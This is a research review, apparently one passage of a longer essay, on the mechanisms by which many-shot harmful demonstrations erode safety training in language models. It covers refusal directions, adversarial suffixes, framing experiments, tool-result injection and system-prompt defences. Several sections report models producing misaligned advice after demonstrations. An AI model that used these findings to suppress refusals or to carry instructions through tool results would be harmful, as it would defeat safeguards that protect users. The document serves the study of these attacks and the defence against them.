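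A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. With thousands of numbers to search, a classifier can often find a pattern that has no effect on the reply. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) treats a correct logit-lens prediction as stronger evidence, because the logit lens decodes activations in the same way that the model computes its own output.

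To test whether a component causes a behavior, researchers change the component and measure how the output changes. They can remove an attention head by setting its output to zero, or patch it by replacing its output with the one it produced on a different prompt. If patching a head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.35, the head's measured effect is 0.25. These tests can mislead too. A head's output may never be near zero in normal use, so removing it can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. Other heads can also compensate for a missing one and hide its effect.

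### Wrong labels and the critical layer

Halawi and colleagues studied how models imitate mistakes by using the logit lens and by removing parts of the model. They gave 11 models, three of them instruction-tuned, up to 40 demonstrations of text classification. The labels in a prompt were either all correct or all consistently wrong; for example, every positive review might be labeled "negative". The 14 datasets covered tasks such as classifying sentiment, topics and hate speech.

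GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 demonstrations with wrong labels than after 40 with correct ones. The model was learning the swapped labels rather than just getting confused, because on tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label that the demonstrations implied about twice as often as it did with no demonstrations.

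In the early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy for prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. This was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. After the critical layer, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to wrongly labelled prompts than running the whole model.

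To find out which part of the later layers was responsible, they removed the attention heads, the MLPs (the parts that process each token separately) or both. This table shows average accuracy with wrong labels:

| Model | Full model | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
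| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the evidence is weaker for GPT2-XL, and GPT-NeoX shows no clear effect.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that copy wrong labels. They used a toy dataset in which a prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reached "beet", some heads attended to "sport" after the earlier vegetables and made the model more likely to give the same answer. Removing the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly, about 1 per cent of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct labels barely changed, and removing five random heads had little effect. Most of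 the gap remained, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

This slightly favours the gradient-descent account, because the heads compare a new input with each demonstration and pass on the labels of similar ones, much as the attention layer did in the regression example. But copying from similar examples doesn't require gradient descent, and the sharp split is hard to reconcile with one small training step per layer. The Bayesian account implies nothing about which layers should matter. The early-token account barely applies here, since the answers are single labels and no safety training opposes the wrong ones.

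### From wrong labels to harmful replies

Wrong labels are an imperfect substitute for harmful replies. The models learned what the correct labels mean in pretraining, but refusal comes from later training, so a chat model's early layers may not favour refusal the way GPT-J's favoured the correct label. An attention head can also copy a wrong label word for word from the prompt, whereas the answer to a new harmful request isn't there to copy.

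The comparison works best for the yes-or-no personality questions, where the answer is also a word from the prompt and the right choice depends on the statement. A head that found similar statements and copied their answers could produce much of the effect. With long harmful replies, copying could supply a compliant opening but not the detailed answer. Copying would then matter most if the early-token account is right that the rest of the reply tends to follow from its opening.

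### A summary that works in another prompt

Demonstrations can also affect a model through a compact summary of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* by moving an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt pairs apple with red and lime with green, then ends with "plum" and an arrow. The researchers record the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then give the model only "corn" and an arrow, and replace that arrow's activation with the recorded one. If the recorded activation, called the task vector, encodes the task of naming a colour, the model should answer "yellow" without seeing any demonstrations.

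Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks on models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The transplanted vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

A task vector could override demonstrations in the same prompt. When the demonstrations changed verbs to the past tense but the inserted vector came from a task that added "-ing", LLaMA 7B gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other tests with conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

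Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar summary to individual attention heads. They gave models prompts with shuffled answers, then patched in each head's average output from prompts with correct answers. In GPT-J, the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer were mainly in early-middle layers. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the task. The next table shows accuracy on six tasks before and after adding this vector about a third of the way through the network. It includes only questions that each model answered correctly with ten correct demonstrations.

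| Model | Shuffled answers, before | Shuffled answers, after | No demonstrations, before | No demonstrations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word means, adding the vector for opposites raised how often it produced the word's opposite from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. Adding a vector in the last layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer itself.

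These results fit the Bayesian account well. A model that had inferred the task would need to carry forward only its conclusion, and the same conclusion should work for many new inputs. The model seems to be recognising a familiar task more than learning a new one. When Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector for translating French into English, "English" was among the top tokens even though the word was absent from the prompt.

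But a task vector isn't necessarily a posterior, because neither study showed that it holds separate weights for competing tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, which a simple average would also produce. Anthropic built its averaging model, one of its two toy explanations of the power law, as a simplified version of these findings. The findings can also fit the gradient-descent account, if a temporary change learned from the demonstrations applies to every new input. All the main tests used short, simple tasks, and a tendency to answer harmful requests may not fit into one vector.

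### How unfamiliar speaker labels become familiar

Anthropic replaced the usual labels for the user and the assistant with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and tracked whether, as the conversation went on, the model came to represent the new labels like the old ones.

Anthropic first averaged activations at the usual labels over 1,000 conversations and subtracted the user average from the assistant average, which gave a vector pointing from "user" towards "assistant". It then measured how closely activations at the new labels lined up with this vector, at layer 27 of 60, in 100 other conversations. Over the first few exchanges, activations at the new label for the assistant's turns moved towards the assistant end, and those at the new label for the user's turns moved towards the user end. Activations at the usual labels changed little.

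The most informative version began with a message from the assistant, which is unusual for a chat model. In one such conversation, the representations of the two new labels were reversed at first and later became correct. The labels alternated from the start, so alternation alone can't explain the change, and the model must have used what each speaker wrote.

This favours the Bayesian account, because the model starts with an expectation about who speaks first and revises it as evidence accumulates. It also helps explain why unfamiliar labels moved the intercept of Anthropic's power law but barely changed its slope, because after a few exchanges the model represents the new labels much like the usual ones. The evidence is correlational, though, and the conversations were ordinary, so the measurement tracks who is speaking, not whether the assistant will comply.

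### The refusal direction

The effect of safety training is easier to locate inside the model than the effect of demonstrations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, but hardly changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as when a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

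The model therefore still had the ability to answer, as the Bayesian account requires. A single direction also fits the idea that safety training works like a shift in log-odds that other influences can cancel. But the direction could equally be whatever makes a refusal opening likely, which would fit the early-token account. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these accounts because the intervention covered every token, not just the start of the reply.

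Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, in a small Qwen model. The suffix reduced the refusal direction almost to the level found for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length left the direction strong.

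Demonstrations might work partly by drawing attention away from the final request, which a long prompt could do without any inference or implicit training. However, the random suffix is evidence against length as the only cause, and the experiment covered only one suffix in one model.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of unclear ones, and found that each had its own direction. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off, in which refusing more of the harmful requests meant also refusing more of the harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model may therefore still represent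 a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal, harm or danger.

### Abilities that safety training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how preference training makes a model less toxic. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and every set of them had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

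An MLP adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the current activation matches that vector's trigger. Lee and colleagues identified vectors that promote insults and swear words, and found that DPO left both the vectors and their triggers intact. Small changes elsewhere shifted the activations so that they matched these triggers less. For example, if DPO lowers a match score from 0.5 to −0.1, the vector adds almost nothing, because the MLP turns negative scores into values near zero. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic output back by reactivating the vectors.

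Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, asked how a model separates safe from unsafe requests. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which safety depended on combining a task with an object, as with designing a bicycle and designing a bomb. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted outputs. For each input they calculated

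τ = distance to the average unsafe activation − distance to the average safe activation

τ is an input's distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe one, so an input at distances 8 and 5 has a τ of 3 and lies on the safe side. Safety training pushed the two groups apart, especially in deeper layers, and stronger training methods separated them further. The change in the MLP weights strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones.

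Successful attacks had activations close to those of safe inputs, so this change had little effect on them. Jain and colleagues' attacks didn't use demonstrations, but the pattern resembles the drift that Chen and colleagues saw in Llama and Qwen as harmful demonstrations accumulated. Jain and colleagues also found the separation in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but they compared these with pretrained models, so other parts of the later training may have contributed to it.

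Both studies support the Bayesian account's claim that safety training suppresses harmful behaviour without deleting it. The other accounts also depend only on this claim, since demonstrations can restore an ability that is still there, whatever the mechanism. Neither study's main model resembles a modern chatbot. Toxicity in GPT-2 is mostly a matter of word choice, and Jain and colleagues' small transformers signalled refusal with a single special token.

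### Harm that stays readable late in a reply

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of harm in the middle of long replies. Chat models see a short header of special tokens before each assistant turn. The researchers inserted this header partway through harmful and harmless replies, then trained probes to tell the two apart using the model's activations at the header tokens. The probes classified more than 99.5 per cent of validation examples correctly in models from several families. Probes on the last token of the reply itself did consistently worse.

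Harm also became easier to read from the header as the reply grew longer, while the last token's activations became harder to separate. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by reading different positions, which may explain part of the disagreement over whether a successful attack removes the model's representation of harm. Chen and colleagues measured the last token of the prompt, where the signs of harm seemed to fade. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness from the request itself and refusal from a later token.

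Zhang and colleagues also tested what the header does by inserting it into a harmful reply and letting the model continue. The model often refused. Without the header, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful reply. With the header, it refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 tokens. This is causal evidence that the model could still respond to the harm, whereas a probe might detect only the topic of a conversation.

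It is also some of the best internal evidence for the early-token account. The header marks the start of a reply, where safety training usually places refusals, so inserting it gives the model a new opening. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues introduced extends refusal beyond the opening, but its effect weakens later in the reply. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set. A probe on the inserted header detected nearly all of these replies.

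Many-shot prompts raise a difficulty for this explanation. They contain a header before every demonstrated reply and another right before the model's own. If harm is easy to detect at headers that follow a lot of harmful text, it should also be easy to detect at the last one, yet the model can still comply. The demonstrations would then have changed how the model responds to harm without hiding the harm. The Bayesian account fits this most naturally, because the demonstrations would be evidence of a character that complies despite the harm. To test this, researchers would need to measure the model's representations of harm and refusal separately at the last header as they add demonstrations.

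### How the training method shapes refusal

Different training methods can make models refuse in different ways internally, even when they start from the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a relative of DPO.

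In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest between layers 22 and 30 after the first two methods, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning-based training. Patching showed the largest effects on refusal in late layers, though the components responsible varied. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary supervised training, and it suppressed refusal. After reasoning-based training, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal.

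In Gemma with reasoning-based training, steering towards refusal lowered the harmful-response rate by 18.8 percentage points in the layers where the refusal direction was strongest, but by only 5.8 points in the layers where patching had the largest effects. Steering also affected more than refusal. In Llama with ordinary supervised training, strong steering cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5 per cent to zero. Earlier work found that steering can act like a change in the prior, but only in a few layers. This result is another reason not to treat steering and a change in the prior as equivalent.

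Nguyen and colleagues trained ORPO on 11,179 prompts and the other methods on 20,000, because ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the data may account for some of the differences between methods. Decisions on borderline prompts were also unstable. Between two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

These results count against any account that reduces safety training to one number, such as a lower prior. Two models could refuse equally often on ordinary tests and still respond differently to demonstrations because they compute refusal differently. That would fit the difference Dai and Patel found between OLMo's supervised and DPO versions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test prompts with accumulating demonstrations, so we don't yet know whether the internal differences they found explain such results.

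## Which features of the demonstrations matter

A harmful demonstration combines harmful text, an example of how an assistant behaves, and a format that prompts the model to continue. Adding demonstrations increases all three, so varying only the number of demonstrations can't show which one changes the model's replies.

### Labels and format

Research on ordinary tasks first suggested that format matters more than content. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than five percentage points, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

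Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in several of the setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Demonstrations that contained only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format. The model already learned to match inputs to answers during pretraining.

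*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) later narrowed this conclusion, reporting that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences between them. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, so mislabelling half the demonstrations would lower it by about 15 points. On one hate-speech dataset, accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Labels mattered least on tasks the models could barely do, so those results are weak evidence of what a model learns from labels.

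Labels that contradict a model's pretraining are also hard to learn from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) concludes that models can learn new tasks from labels in a prompt but can't fully overcome associations from pretraining. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models trained to swap Yes and No answers did much better after fine-tuning than with demonstrations alone. The swapped sentiment labels in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also took many more demonstrations to learn than the personalities did. Demonstrations seem to work best when they draw on something the model can already do, as harmful demonstrations probably do.

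Random labels are a poor comparison for harmful demonstrations because harmful demonstrations all favour the same kind of response, unlike random labels. Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested a closer case by giving six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then a question whose correct answer was the other label. Their accuracy was 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. One demonstration with the other label raised accuracy from zero to 100 per cent if it came just before the question, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

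When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and the correct answer less than 0.2 per cent. Ming Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because no sensible concept would label animals with nonsense. However, the result counts only against versions of the account in which every source is a meaningful task, since a predictor that had learned from pretraining that lists reuse their labels would do the same. The result also may not hold for chat models, because the usual chat format cut the loss of accuracy to 18 points in one Llama model and reversed the pattern in one Qwen model.

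### The same harmful answers in two frames

Liu and colleagues separated harmful text from its presentation more directly. They drew ten non-overlapping sets of eight answers from a public collection of reckless financial advice, and ten more from a collection of advice about extreme sports. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each set in two formats. In the first, each answer appeared as an assistant's reply to its original question, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the next reply. In the second, the same answers appeared word for word as document excerpts to consult, without the questions.

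Gemini then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Each rate below comes from 640 replies.

| Advice in the prompt | Misaligned, as demonstrations | Misaligned, as documents | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
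| Financial | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The difference was positive for all twenty sets of answers. It persisted when Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the difference was 27.4 points for financial advice and 30.0 for sports. In one example, Gemini advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off friends and family back home. With the same harmful answers framed as documents, it suggested gradually learning the language and making connections.

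The content of the demonstrations also mattered. In smaller tests, demonstrations of bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 4.7 per cent of the time, while demonstrations of false beliefs, which are not especially harmful in themselves, did so about 17 per cent of the time.

### Asking the model to continue

The two frames differ in several ways at once, since the documents lack the questions, the open slot and the appearance of past behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of financial answers in eight formats:

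| Format | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a header | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

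Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples eliminated the effect, so the layout alone was not enough. The instruction to continue mattered much more, and it made documents more effective than the original demonstrations.

Harmful content was still necessary. Gemini gave no misaligned answers to the 35 unrelated questions when the same instruction was combined with sensible advice of matching topic and length. With harmful advice, 54.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for both finance and sports.

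Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict the figure of 68.0 per cent, since a model that continues a reckless style on request is following an instruction. The difference between plain demonstrations and plain documents is better evidence about demonstrations. It appeared again in four new layouts, none of which asked for imitation. On 35 new questions chosen to bring out undesirable traits, the differences ranged from 51 to 68 points.

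Even without demonstrations, a description of a misaligned character led to misaligned answers 68.8 per cent of the time in the financial test and 42.2 per cent in the sports test.

### Assistant turns and tool results

Another experiment varied who appeared to have produced the harmful text. Liu and colleagues put the answers either in genuine earlier assistant turns or in the results of tool calls, which is how a model receives information from outside software. Each version came with and without an instruction to continue the pattern. These are the rates of misaligned answers without and with the instruction, from 105 replies each:

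| Model and advice | Assistant turns | Tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, financial | 4.8% → 52.4% | 0.0% → 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% → 45.7% | 1.0% → 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, financial | 0.0% → 35.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% → 19.0% | 0.0% → 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction almost equally in both cases, whereas Grok mostly ignored it when the text came from a tool. The percentage difference for Grok is large, but the evidence for it is weaker because the questions came from only seven groups, and the test across those groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

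Without the instruction, demonstrations given as genuine assistant turns had almost no effect on Gemini. This is surprising because demonstrations written out inside a single message had produced misaligned answers more than half the time on the same 35 questions. The difference fits Anthropic's suggestion that safety training has less effect outside the standard conversation format, but neither study tested that directly.

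A system prompt could also remove the effect. Liu and colleagues took user messages that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, some with false claims of authority. Without changing these messages, they added a system prompt that described the enclosed text as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to zero in all four tests. The system prompt changed both the description of the text and the priority of the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. The experiment also used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapted to the system prompt might do better.

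### Human checks and differences between models

Some of these differences could have arisen because an AI judge scored the two frames' replies inconsistently. To check, two people independently labelled 320 replies from the main experiment without seeing which frame each came from. They agreed on 98 per cent, and a third person settled the rest. The final human rates for demonstrations were 31.3 per cent in finance and 26.3 per cent in sports, compared with zero and 1.3 per cent for documents. The judge's rates were similar.

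In a smaller check of the later experiments, one person confirmed all 14 replies that the judge had called misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed. All 20 came from prompts that asked the model to continue the pattern. The sample was chosen to include difficult cases, so it can't be used to correct the overall rate, but it suggests that the judge understated the effect of that instruction.

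The bigger limitation is that few models were susceptible. Liu and colleagues first screened models using two replies to each of 16 questions, then ran larger tests on some of the models. The table includes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

| Model | Demonstrated content | As demonstrations | As documents | Replies per rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Financial advice | 40.6% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | Financial advice | 10.9% | 0.0% | 128 |
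| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Financial advice | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0.0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Either | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |

The zeros in the last row rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. A model with Kimi's 6.2 per cent rate would have about a 13 per cent chance of producing no misaligned answers in 32 independent replies. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent difference between frames, even with 128 demonstrations in some tests. They mostly refused or became incoherent.

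A model that resists this kind of spread may still comply with harmful requests after harmful demonstrations, because the two tests measure different behaviour. The susceptible models are commercial services, and their developers can change them without renaming them. Liu and colleagues saved the replies and access dates, but nobody can be sure of repeating the experiment on the same version of Gemini.

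### Prompt length

In Gemini, the rate of misaligned answers after financial demonstrations fell from about 40 per cent with two to eight demonstrations to 27.4 per cent with 16 and 7.8 per cent with 64. The rate did not fall steadily with false-belief demonstrations, and was 14.3 per cent with eight and 12.7 per cent with 64. The tests used only one set of examples for each kind of content, so the particular examples may have caused part of the change.

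Prompt length may also affect refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant text alone can lower refusals in some models and raise them in others, so a change seen when demonstrations are added may be partly due to the longer prompt. A better test would keep the length fixed by replacing some of the harmful demonstrations with neutral text. Few of the curves that researchers use to compare the accounts include this control.

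### Safety instructions combined with examples

Demonstrations, even harmless ones, can also change how well a safety instruction works. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* compares two short system prompts. The role prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and the task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe replies. The researchers tested each prompt alone, with three ordinary questions and answers, and with three refusals of harmful requests. They applied six known jailbreak methods to 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that a safety classifier labeled safe.

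| Model | Role prompt alone | With ordinary examples | With refusals | Task prompt alone | With ordinary examples | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
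| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

The effect is clearest in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the same three refusals raised the safe rate by 4.5 points with the role prompt and lowered it by 13.6 points with the task prompt.

The general pattern is weaker. The researchers report that examples improved the role prompt by an average of about 2 points and weakened the task prompt by 6.6 to 8.7 points. But the role prompt averages exclude the reasoning model, which did badly, while the task prompt averages include it. Over all five models, ordinary examples improved the role prompt by 0.1 points and refusal examples weakened it by 0.9 points. On average across the study's four datasets, examples weakened the role prompt slightly and the task prompt by 3 to 4 points, with large differences between models.

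The researchers suggest that refusals strengthen the model's inference that it is a safe assistant, whereas extra text draws attention away from a task instruction. But the two prompts occupy the same position and have similar lengths, so extra text should draw attention away from both about equally. The study also used only one wording of each prompt, so it is hard to attribute the difference to roles and tasks in general.

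### What framing means for each account

On the Bayesian account, the way demonstrations are framed can be evidence about who is speaking, so demonstrations presented as a document are weak evidence about the assistant that receives them. This explanation is plausible, but it is too flexible unless someone states in advance how strong the evidence from each frame should be.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give an example of a more exact prediction. In their experiments, a message from a tool or a user proposes an answer. For an ideal Bayesian reader, the message should change the log-odds of the proposed answer against another answer by

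log[r/(1 − r)] − log ν

Here r is the probability that the source is right, and ν is the probability that a mistaken source would give this answer if the other answer were correct. If r is 0.9 and mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, ν is 1/9 and the change is 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4. Because r is fixed beforehand, the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

When nine models were shown a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave their own initial preferences only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' theorem requires. The weight also depended on whether the answer came from a user or a tool. Suppose a model's initial log-odds for the proposed answer are −4.6, or 1 to 99, and the evidence adds 4.4. Under Bayes' theorem, the model would end at −0.2, slightly below even odds. If it gave its initial preference a weight of 0.4, it would end at about 2.6, or odds of 13 to 1. If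 models treated demonstrations of compliance in the same way, a low prior on harmful behaviour would protect them less than Bayes' theorem implies. This is only a hypothesis, because a proposed answer to a sum is very different from a harmful demonstration.

A comparable test of framing would estimate, before any experiment, how strongly each of the eight formats should suggest that the assistant is reckless rather than careful. The genuine assistant turns would be the hardest to explain, because they look like the most direct evidence about the assistant yet had almost no effect without an instruction. A Bayesian could explain this by saying that Gemini had learned to discount such turns, but only after seeing the result.

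The gradient-descent account has more difficulty explaining the effects of framing. Documents contain no requests paired with replies, so they arguably provide nothing to train on. The negative examples did contain such pairs, with the same harmful answers, yet they had no effect. For the account to hold, the label would have to shrink or reverse each implicit training step, and the plain version gives no reason why it would. A description of a misaligned character contains no training examples, yet it worked about as well as demonstrations or better. A more general temporary change to the weights could fit all these results, but it wouldn't predict them, because such a change can represent the effect of any context.

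The early-token account explains little about this experiment. Many of the questions were harmless, and an aligned model would normally answer them. With no refusal at the start of the reply to remove, the demonstrations must have changed the content of the answers in some other way.

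## Where the accounts agree and where their predictions differ

The early-token account explains little about framing, but that doesn't refute it, because it answers a different question from the other two accounts.

### Three different questions

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for studying the mind to language models. An explanation at the computational level states what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. One at the algorithmic level describes the procedure that approximates this solution, and one at the implementation level describes the parts that carry out the procedure. The paper compares this with flight, where aerodynamics constrains every bird but species flap and soar in different ways.

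The Bayesian account works at the computational level, specifying how far demonstrations should change the model's predictions, given what the model learned in pretraining. The gradient-descent account is algorithmic and proposes the steps by which the predictions change. Both could be true of the same model, which might approximate the right posterior by taking gradient steps.

The early-token account doesn't fit any of these levels. It describes what safety training changed, and therefore how much the demonstrations have to overcome, but not how they do so.

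Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly follows it, because the departures show what needs an algorithmic explanation. On this view, the errors that language models make with coin flips are a reason to look for the procedure the models use, not to abandon the Bayesian account. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because no experiment can count against it if every failed prediction is explained at the algorithmic level.

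The three accounts agree that demonstrations can bring back a behaviour only if the model can still produce it, and that a behaviour that starts out less likely takes more demonstrations to restore. Evidence for either point supports all three.

### Where Bayesian inference and gradient descent coincide

In linear regression, the Bayesian answer and the gradient-descent answer can be the same. Suppose y is w times x plus random noise, and the learner has to estimate w. Before seeing any examples, it expects w to follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². The noise follows a bell curve with variance σ². The posterior for w is then also a bell curve, with mean

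w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ), where λ = σ²/τ²

This is also the formula for ridge regression, which chooses the w that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of λw². The penalty corresponds to the prior, with a narrower prior giving a larger λ and an estimate closer to zero.

For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), Σxᵢyᵢ is 10 and Σxᵢ² is 5. If both variances are 1, then λ is 1, w is 10/6, and the prediction at input 3 is 5. Starting from zero with a suitable step size, gradient descent on the ridge objective predicts 3, then 4.2, 4.68 and 4.87, and keeps approaching 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ridge regression as the posterior mean and gradient descent as an iterative approximation for a learner with limited computation.

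Gradient descent can come close to the Bayesian answer even without the penalty. In the earlier example, its predictions were 3, 4.5 and 5.25 on the way to 6, so it passed the Bayesian answer between its second and third steps. Stopping early therefore acts much like a prior. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that with infinitely small steps, stopping at time 1/λ gives at most 1.69 times the expected error of ridge regression with penalty λ.

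*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the formula for a prior centred on any value, not only zero. If the prior in this example were centred on −4, the same two examples would give a w of 1 instead of 1.67. A gradient learner that started from −4 and took few steps would be pulled towards −4 in a similar way. "Training lowered the prior" and "training moved the starting point" can therefore describe the same change.

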